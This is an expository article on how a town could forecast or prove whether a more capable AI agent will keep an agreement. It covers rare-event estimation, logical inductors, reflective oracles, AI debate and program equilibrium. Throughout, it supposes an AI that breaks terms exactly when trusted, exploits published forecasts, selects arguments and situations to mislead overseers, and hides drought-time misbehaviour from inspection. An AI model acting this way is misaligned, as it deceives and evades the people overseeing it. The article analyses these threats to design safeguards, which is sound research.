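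Their best methods used importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for their overrepresentation. Suppose severe droughts make up one situation in 100,000. The town tests S on a set of situations, half of them severe droughts, and S breaks the agreement in 10% of the tests, always during a drought. Severe droughts are 50,000 times as common in the tests as in real life, so the town divides 10% by 50,000 and gets a breach rate of 2 in a million.

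Wu and Hilton's versions used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the score of the chosen token. A simpler version that adjusted each position in the text separately did better on the smaller models, while one that accounted for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling has to find at least one example of the rare output, and sometimes no feasible search can find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. S could similarly behave well until it sees a particular signal that the town cannot guess.

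They therefore also tried a method that needs no examples. It splits the model's internal activity on each run into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines the first part from each run with the remainder from every other run. If the two parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. In these tests the method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

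Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and tokens but questioned how Wu and Hilton had compared the methods. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, where the original scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton had handled this by using the known true probabilities to fit a correction to the estimates, but someone assessing S would not know the true probabilities.

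The scoring formula also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu designed a formula that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates.

They also introduced a new method, which estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common steps. For example, the town could estimate how often S takes the water below 70%, how often it then goes below 60%, and so on down to the 40% limit. If each of the four steps has a probability of 1 in 20, the whole event has a probability of 1 in 160,000, but each step is common enough to measure. Parulekar and Liu do this with patterns of internal activity, moving them gradually towards ones that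 would produce the chosen token.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method of recombining activity did better because it tends to overestimate. A town that fears a breach more than a missed deal might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is usually less accurate.

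Even the "true" probabilities are unreliable for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The more serious limitation is that the event is always a single token, produced in response to random text, while a breach by S would more likely consist of a long series of acts, each harmless by itself. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to this case, since it estimates how often a model gives a harmful full answer to a fixed prompt. The researchers alter the model's activity so that harmful answers become common, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

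### Testing a forecaster before the answers are known

The town could ask a language model for the probability of Keep(7), but would then need a way to judge the model's forecasting before situation 7 arrives.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) look for sets of answers that a bettor could exploit, much as traders do in a logical inductor. For example, a model is inconsistent if it puts 20% on a drought, 50% on a breach if there is a drought, and 15% on both happening, since the first two figures imply a 10% chance of both. The larger the bettor's guaranteed profit, the worse the inconsistency.

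Among the forecasters tested, those with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early warning of poor forecasts. A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, though, and a developer who trained a model to pass these checks would weaken the connection between consistency and accuracy.

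A model may also state one probability and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes everything the model knows about the diagnosis, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill.

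Suppose a model gives Keep(n) a probability of 80% in each of 90 situations. When prompted separately for a decision on whether to sign, it outputs yes in 60 of them and no in 30. S then complies in 54 of the 60 and 18 of the 30. The 80% is perfectly calibrated across all 90 situations, but S complies in 90% of those where the model's decision is yes and 60% of those where it is no. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. A town that uses a model as its forecaster should probably get both a probability and a decision from it.

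These tests concern forecasts about the world. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) instead studied how well one model predicts another. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same record of behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them, which suggests they had some access to facts about themselves that were not in the record. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

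If S has this advantage too, its own forecast of Keep(7) could be better informed than anyone else's. The town could ask S for that forecast, but S might have reasons to mislead them. An outside forecaster has no such reasons but has less information. The study also doesn't measure how accuracy falls as the gap in ability grows, which the town would most like to know.

### What settled conjectures say about confidence

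Mathematicians have made logical forecasts for centuries, and two famous ones were settled in the autumn of 2026. Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the primes are distributed, to be true, and in November an AI-assisted proof showed that it is. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply two n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey, who found the first n log n method with van der Hoeven, wrote in an October 2026 note on the new algorithm that mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the limit.

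The presumption of independence suggests that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses a related problem, in which a number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If these values behave like independent coin tosses, the total for the first N numbers should be roughly √N in size. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total never grows much faster than √N.

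Belief in the n log n limit seems to have rested more on nobody having found a faster method. A town that trusts an agreement because it cannot think of a way for S to get round it is relying on the same kind of evidence. One counterexample would overturn such a belief, and a better searcher may find one.

Mathematicians got one of the two claims right, which is some evidence that they are overconfident. Suppose they had put 95% on each claim, and the claims were independent. If they were well calibrated, the chance of exactly one being false was 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If claims they hold with this much confidence are true only 75% of the time, the chance was 37.5%. The result therefore favours this degree of overconfidence over good calibration by about four to one.

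That calculation wrongly treats the two cases as a random sample. People remember them because they are famous, and an overturned belief makes a better story than a confirmed one. The 95% is also invented. "Widely believed" could mean 80% or 99%, which would lead to different conclusions. Conjectures also differ in how likely they are to be settled. Someone can refute "no faster method exists" with one algorithm, but proving it requires ruling out every possible algorithm, so the false claims of this kind may tend to be settled first.

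Counting more cases helps only if they are independent. Aaronson reported that OpenAI's algorithms also beat n log n for the Fourier transform, which fast multiplication relies on. Counting this as another failed forecast would largely be counting the same mistake twice.

A proper test would need a long list of conjectures with probabilities written down in advance, including conjectures that are still unsettled. Even a hundred independent claims, each given a 95% probability, would leave a lot of room for luck, because about five should be false but anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. Mathematicians' predictions don't affect whether a conjecture is true, but the town's forecast might affect what S does if S can read it before acting.

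## Forecasting an agent that knows the forecast

If the town publishes its probability for Keep(7), S can read it before acting and may then act differently, which can make the forecast wrong. Keeping the probability secret may not prevent this, because a smarter S could rerun the town's forecasting program and get the same number.

### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's diagonal lemma lets logicians formally write a sentence about its own price, such as "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the reasoner prices this sentence at 95 cents, it is false and the price should have been near 0, but if the reasoner prices it at 10 cents, it is true and the price should have been near a dollar.

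For any fraction p between 0 and 1, let χ(n) be the sentence "my price on day n is below p", which is true exactly when the reasoner prices it below p that day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to p:

Pₙ(χ(n)) → p as n grows.

They call this paradox resistance. To see why it holds, take p = 0.8 and suppose the price kept falling below 75 cents. The sentence would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share for less than 75 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. By holding one unsettled share at a time, the trader would make unlimited money at limited risk. If the price kept rising above 85 cents, the sentence would be false on those days, so a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents.

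Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this same claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true, or that it is false, gives you a reason to think the opposite. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

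These prices of about 80 cents are also right on average, in a limited sense. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved an unbiasedness theorem, which compares each price with the truth, counted as 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. For sentences like these, the average gap between the two keeps returning to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero. So if the share of true sentences converges, it converges to 80%.

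### Why orders must change gradually

Paradox resistance depends on the rule that a trader's orders must change continuously with prices. Without the rule, if p = 0.5, a trader could buy a share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one if it was 50 cents or above, and so profit at any price the market set.

This trader is ruled out because a trader's order must change continuously with the price. A trader who sells a full share at exactly 50 cents must also sell nearly a full share at 49.9999 cents, where the sentence is true and the sale loses about 50 cents. An order that changes gradually is zero at some price, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that reasoners with limited computing power could use continuity more generally to avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

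### An agreement that S breaks whenever the town trusts it

Garrabrant and colleagues do not apply the theorem to agreements, so the following derivation is ours. Suppose S keeps the terms exactly when the town's stated probability is below 0.9, perhaps because a more confident town would stop inspecting the pumps. The town signs exactly when that probability is at least 0.9. The town forecasts with a logical inductor, and S can compute the inductor's prices.

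1. For each n, the deductive process can eventually prove from S's code that Keep(n) is true if and only if Pₙ(Keep(n)) < 0.9.
2. Keep(n) is therefore a paradoxical sentence with p = 0.9, and its price tends to 0.9.
3. Whenever the price is at least 0.9, the town signs and S breaks the agreement. Whenever the price is lower, the town refuses, although S would have kept the terms.

S breaks every agreement that the town signs, but the town never stops signing for good. If the price stayed below 0.9 from some day on, every later Keep(n) would be true and the prices would be about 0.1 too low forever, which the unbiasedness theorem rules out.

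A run of 1,000 situations might look like this:

| Price of Keep(n) | Situations | The town | S, with the agreement in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8999 | 900 | Refuses | Would keep the terms |
| 0.9001 | 100 | Signs | Breaks them |

The town signs 100 agreements and S keeps none of them, even though the forecasts look well calibrated. They are all about 90%, and Keep(n) is true 90% of the time.

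The town could have predicted this by checking the price of a different sentence, "Keep(n) is true and its price on day n is at least 0.9". That sentence is provably false for every n, so a logical inductor learns to price it near zero. The town needed to know how likely S was to comply in the situations where the town signs, but it asked how likely S was to comply in situation n.

### Signing with a probability

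The town can protect itself by making its chance of signing rise continuously with the price. For example, it could never sign at a price of 0.89 or less, always sign at 0.91 or more, and in between sign with probability

w = (price − 0.89) / 0.02.

At a price of 0.8999 the chance of signing is 49.5%, and at 0.9001 it is 50.5%. In the 1,000 situations above, the town would sign about 446 agreements that S keeps and about 50 that S breaks. S now keeps roughly 90% of the signed agreements, as forecast, even though it has not changed its rule.

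The unbiasedness theorem explains why this works. It covers weighted averages as well as plain ones, provided that a polynomial-time program can work out the weights as a continuous function of the prices. Let Kᵢ be 1 if Keep(i) is true and 0 otherwise. With the chance of signing as the weight wᵢ, the average error in the signed cases is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(Keep(i)) − Kᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

The theorem applies to the gradual rule under some conditions, but not to a strict cut-off at 0.9, because the cut-off jumps from 0 to 1.

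- The weights must add up to infinity. If the town signed only at prices above 0.95 while the price settled at 0.9, it would sign a limited number of agreements and the theorem would guarantee nothing about them.
- The average error must converge, or the reasoner must get adequate feedback. Feedback is adequate if a polynomial-time program can work out how each weighted case turned out before the reasoner has to price the next one. The town could arrange this by leaving long gaps between agreements. Without convergence or feedback, the error keeps returning to zero but may be large in between.
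- S must not be able to predict or influence the random draw. The theorem concerns the chances of signing, and the actual signatures will match those chances only if the draw is independent of whether S would comply.

The range over which the chance rises also has to be wide compared with the fluctuations in the price. If the range were only 0.8999 to 0.9001, the town would again sign all of the broken agreements in the example and none of the others. For any fixed range, the guarantee holds in the long run, but the theorem doesn't show how long that takes.

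### Two agents that forecast each other

So far S has reacted to the town's forecast, but S may also need to forecast the town. If the town's program runs S's code to predict what S will do, and S's code runs the town's program, neither finishes.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched.

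Their solution uses an imaginary reflective oracle, which programs can query about other programs that query the same oracle. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer with a fair coin toss. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

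An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating a world that may contain other agents like itself. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 37.5%. This formula gives more than half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the program's probability of returning 1 is more than half. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes action 0.

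Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

An inspection game with invented numbers shows what this implies for compliance. S gets 0 for keeping the terms, gains 1 if it breaks them undetected, and loses 4 if it breaks them and the town inspects. The town loses 1 if it inspects, whether or not S breaks the terms, and 10 if S breaks them and it doesn't inspect. In equilibrium the town inspects 20% of the time, which makes S indifferent between keeping and breaking the terms. S breaks them 10% of the time, which makes the town indifferent about inspecting.

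The correct forecast of compliance is therefore 90%, and it depends on the town's costs rather than S's. Raising S's penalty from 4 to 9 would halve the rate of inspections but leave compliance at 90%. Halving the cost of an inspection would raise compliance to 95%. As with the paradoxical sentences, the forecast settles at the value that leaves whoever reacts to it undecided.

### The grain of truth

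An equilibrium describes players who already predict each other correctly. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 how players might learn to do so in a game that repeats forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, a condition called a grain of truth, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

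The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs. The set of strategies a player considers possible must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. A player who expects the other to defect in round 50 may want to defect in round 49, and that strategy is also in the set.

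Finding a much larger set of strategies took more than two decades. Wyeth and colleagues use all the strategies that a program can compute using a shared reflective oracle. This set contains every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs eventually come close to equilibrium play. If they also don't know the game, they can still approach equilibrium by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting as if it were true. A program without the oracle can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't determine how accurate its approximation is.

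*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that predict a whole universe, including themselves. It proves that there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies the older theory to language models. Kang assumes a grain of truth and proves that agents who update like Bayesians and act on a randomly drawn hypothesis eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof excludes certain games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which an opponent can beat any move a player commits to. Kang also tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games and reports that the results matched the theory. According to that theory, agents who predict only the next move can reach an equilibrium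 of a single round, but they generally cannot sustain cooperation that depends on later consequences, as many agreements do.

### Why equality matters

In Kang's experiments the model played against copies of itself. The theoretical results similarly assume that all the players consult the same oracle and that none can out-compute the others.

This was already an advance on earlier theory. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that the standard ideal predictor, and the ideal agent built on it, cannot handle environments containing other systems as powerful as themselves. Reflective oracles make it possible to predict equally powerful systems, but the town has to forecast a more powerful one. The paper notes that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can predict any ordinary program, but in general cannot predict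 another machine with that oracle. If S had such an oracle and the town did not, S could predict the town perfectly, but the town could not do the same for S.

A grain of truth would not close this gap. The town has S's code, so it can assign probability 1 to S's real strategy, which is more than the condition requires, but it still can't work out what that strategy will do in situation 7. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that players can calculate what each of their hypotheses predicts.

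Paradox resistance doesn't require the town to have as much computing power as S. S can spend any finite amount of computation on reading the price and reacting to it, as long as a fast program can write down the sentences and the deductive process can eventually prove how they depend on the price. But the town's prices are only right on average in the long run, while S may know the answer in every case.

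### Evidence that S selects

S can also influence the forecast by choosing what the town sees. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a superintelligent adviser who knows the answer to a question and argues before a human who doesn't. The human updates on each argument but ignores that the adviser selected it, a mistake called selection neglect. Each argument for a false answer multiplies the weight the human gives that answer by e (about 2.7). Each argument for the true answer multiplies its weight by e^(1+λ), where λ measures how much easier the truth is to defend and may be negative.

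Suppose the town thinks there is a 10% chance that S will comply, and S presents five arguments that it will. If S is lying, the odds of compliance rise from 1:9 to about 16:1, a probability of 94%. But if S could have found five equally good arguments whatever it was going to do, they are not evidence, and the probability should stay at 10%.

An adviser can mislead the town without being hostile. In Sornwanee's model, the adviser gets a reward of 1 if the human accepts its answer, plus a smaller amount ε if the human is right. Suppose the town is 90% sure that S will comply, S will actually break the agreement, and λ is 0.2. One honest argument raises the town's probability of a breach from 10% to only 27%. The town still expects compliance, so the adviser does better by agreeing with it. A second honest argument would raise the probability to 55%, so a longer conversation lets a well-meaning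 adviser convince the town of the truth, but it also gives a hostile adviser more time to entrench a mistake.

Sornwanee considers advisers who argue with each other. They name their answers in turn and then present evidence in rounds. The human chooses among the answers named, and the advisers who backed the chosen answer share the reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to defend, and every adviser slightly prefers the human to be wrong. Two advisers will then both tell the truth, but adding a third will make all of them lie.

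When two advisers disagree, the evidence is almost balanced, so the truth's small advantage decides the outcome and an adviser gains nothing by lying. With three advisers, the answer with two supporters wins despite that advantage, so the advisers' slight preference for error decides the outcome. If the advisers are slightly helpful and the truth is slightly harder to defend, the pattern reverses, and advisers lie when there are two of them but tell the truth when there are three. A town that doesn't know which case it faces can't tell how many advisers to consult. The model also assumes that the advisers reason perfectly about one another, which makes it a poor guide to current systems.

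S could select the situations as well as the arguments. Suppose the town correctly expects S to comply in 90% of 1,000 situations but can't tell which ones. S can tell, and it proposes an agreement only in the 100 where it will break the terms. The unbiasedness theorem doesn't protect the town here, because no fast program could reproduce S's selection from the prices. Treating each proposal as evidence would help. If the reasoner sees the proposal before setting its price and later learns how S behaved, traders can profit by selling shares of Keep(n) whenever S proposes an agreement, until the price falls. The town could instead choose the situations itself.

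### Conditioning on a choice the town has not made

To decide whether to sign, the town has to compare the results of signing and refusing. It will do only one of these, and if it decides by a fixed procedure, the option it doesn't choose is logically impossible. Reasoning about that option can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

Decision theorists illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it chooses by looking for proofs about what each choice would earn. Suppose it finds a proof that "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and so takes the $5. The statement is then true because the agent never takes the $10, and the choice is foolish even though the proof is valid. For some agents of this design, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that such a proof exists.

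The town could make the same mistake with an S that always cheats. Suppose it signs when the price of the statement "if we sign, S will comply" is at least 0.9. The statement is true whenever the town refuses and false whenever it signs. It is therefore true exactly when its price is below 0.9, which makes it another paradoxical sentence. Its price tends to 0.9, and the town keeps signing agreements that S breaks. This is why Keep(n) has to describe a run of S on an input in which the agreement is in force, whether or not the town really signs.

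Conditional probabilities avoid that error but have a related weakness. The town could divide the probability of "we sign and have enough water" by the probability of "we sign". If it is almost sure to refuse, these might be 0.0001 and 0.001, which gives a 10% chance of enough water after signing. Raising the first probability by 0.0005 would change the answer to 60%. As long as the town refuses, it never finds out which estimate was closer.

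Garrabrant and colleagues list questions about impossible situations among their open problems. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but once the theorem was proved, anything followed from its being false. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about such cases before a proof is found, but they have no theorem that guarantees it.

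The town can partly remedy this by signing at random in, say, 1% of situations, whatever the forecast. It then can't be certain that it will refuse, and it sees what happens when it signs. In an endless series of situations, this also makes the signing weights add up to infinity, as the unbiasedness theorem requires. But each random signing could leave the town without water. And if S reacts to the forecast, the town may learn little about what S would do at a forecast of 0.9 from what it does after a random signing at 0.3.

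## When a proof can replace a probability

S can make a published forecast wrong by reacting to it, but it can't make a proof of Keep(n) wrong that way. If the description of situation n includes S having read the proof, the proof already accounts for S's reaction. Game theorists have studied what programs can achieve when each can read the other's code and look for proofs of this kind.

### Programs that read each other

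In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates, which here means keeping an agreement, or defects. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs for each player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who choose separately get 1 each instead of 2.

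In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by switching to a different one. Tennenholtz's example is the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both players submit it, they get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

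Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In this game that guaranteed payoff is 1, which allows some very uneven deals. If one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2.5, and a suitable pair of programs can make this outcome an equilibrium. A smarter agent that proposes the programs might well choose such a pair.

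In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call Tennenholtz's example CliqueBot and note that Howard and McAfee each described a similar program in the 1980s. CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts, so if someone adds a comment to one copy or rewrites it in another programming language, the two versions will defect against each other. CliqueBot is little use for dealing with S, because nobody else is likely to be running S's exact code.

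### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

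Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is harder to see, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a rule for going first. When Critch put a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to fail to find a proof and then defect.

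The proof uses Löb's theorem. For any sentence φ, if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. The quoted statement expresses trust in PA, and PA can prove it only for sentences that PA can also prove. For example, PA cannot prove "if 1+1=3 is provable in PA, then 1+1=3" unless it can also prove that 1+1=3.

Like the paradoxical forecasts in the previous section, the argument for Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. It assumes that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ".

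1. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".
2. Suppose ψ is provable. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves "ψ is provable". Together these give a proof of φ.
3. So if ψ is provable, φ is provable too, and by the assumption φ then holds.
4. Step 3 has established "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA proves ψ.
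5. Since ψ is provable, step 2 gives a proof of φ.

Suppose there are two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The code shows that if B is provable, then A holds, and that if A is provable, then B holds.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
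3. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B both hold.
4. PA can prove step 3 from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates.

Critch argues that a FairBot can't collect 3 instead of 2 by defecting once it has found its proof. A program that defected at that point would have different code, so its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. He says this applies even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer can affect the other.

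### Limiting the length of the proof

No real computer can search through proofs of unlimited length, so Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if the search fails. If k is very small, two copies find no proof and both defect. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate when k is large.

Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate", and let f(k) be a length limit. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. If f(k) grows fast enough (in an efficient proof system, faster than the logarithm of k), the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBotₖ the limit is k itself, which grows much faster than the logarithm of k.

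A limited search can succeed because one proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular value takes only a few more lines that include that number. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 digits in binary, so a search with a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ has far more room than it needs.

Critch extended the result to programs with different designs. They will cooperate with each other if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

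FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. If S works like PrudentBot, a town that offers to cooperate whatever S does risks a breach.

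### A program that trusts until it finds a proof of betrayal

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rebuilt this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, but to rely on the results, a reader has to trust or check by hand only ten definitions.

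FairBotₖ is also called "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect against it. When k is large enough, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than DupocBot. Löb's theorem makes their defection self-fulfilling, just as it does the cooperation of two DupocBots.

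In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell listed as an open problem what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues later used the symmetry between the two programs to prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

1. Their proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels. Swapping the labels throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
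2. Swapping the labels in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse. If we swap them in both programs, we get the same match with the players' positions exchanged.
3. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot is the one that defects.

With Critch's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. CupodBot searched for a proof that DupocBot would defect, which was true, but found none within its limit. A town that signs because nobody has proved that S will cheat is following CupodBot's policy.

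### How much each side has to see

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that see less than their opponent's complete code. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

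They tried two kinds of partial information. The first makes it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike, and the second makes it hard to tell apart programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
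| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. With a caution of 0.8 and the first kind of information, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no population settled there.

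The exact thresholds come from a small set of toy programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers games in which each player can always switch to a different act without changing what the other player sees. In such games, only the equilibria of the original game remain, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. How much the players know about each other makes no difference if none of it is about the act in question. If the town knew almost everything about S except how it behaves in a drought, S could still change that behaviour without the town noticing.

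### Running the other program instead

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs did only this, they would run each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent to see how it would play against this program, and copies that move. This resembles tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

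Suppose ε is 5%. When two such programs meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so there are 19 nested runs on average and about a 0.6% chance of more than 100. But the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. With Critch's payoffs, that opponent gets an average of 1.1, well below the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

With three players, this method can run forever because each program has to run two others. With ε at 5%, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines the number of layers of simulation. A program removes numbers from the start of the list before passing it to the programs it runs, which puts them in a lower layer, and programs in the lowest layer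 act without running anything. The process then halts with probability 1 and can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The researchers also proved that no simulation-based method can achieve all of those outcomes without a shared source of randomness.

Halting also depends on the opponent, since S could be written to run forever whenever it is simulated. The town's program could set a time limit and treat a timeout as defection.

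Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation works on hard-to-interpret programs, such as large neural networks, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything. But a town can't simulate S 20 times if it can't run it even once before the deadline.

### Proving that a successor will comply

S may rewrite itself after signing, or hand the pumps over to a new program. If the successor is smarter than S, S is in the town's position. S has to prove that the successor's actions will meet some standard, without knowing what those actions will be. Fallenstein and Soares call this problem Vingean reflection in a 2015 MIRI report. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* places it alongside logical uncertainty in a research agenda on highly reliable agents.

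One natural design is a successor that performs an act only after finding a proof in PA that the terms permit it. S could then try to reason that if the successor does b, PA must have proved that b is permitted, so b is permitted. Löb's theorem rules out the last step if S also reasons in PA. If PA could prove "if 'b is permitted' is provable, then b is permitted" for every b, it would also prove that every b is permitted, including draining the reservoir. S therefore can't approve a successor that uses the same proof system, even if the successor is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

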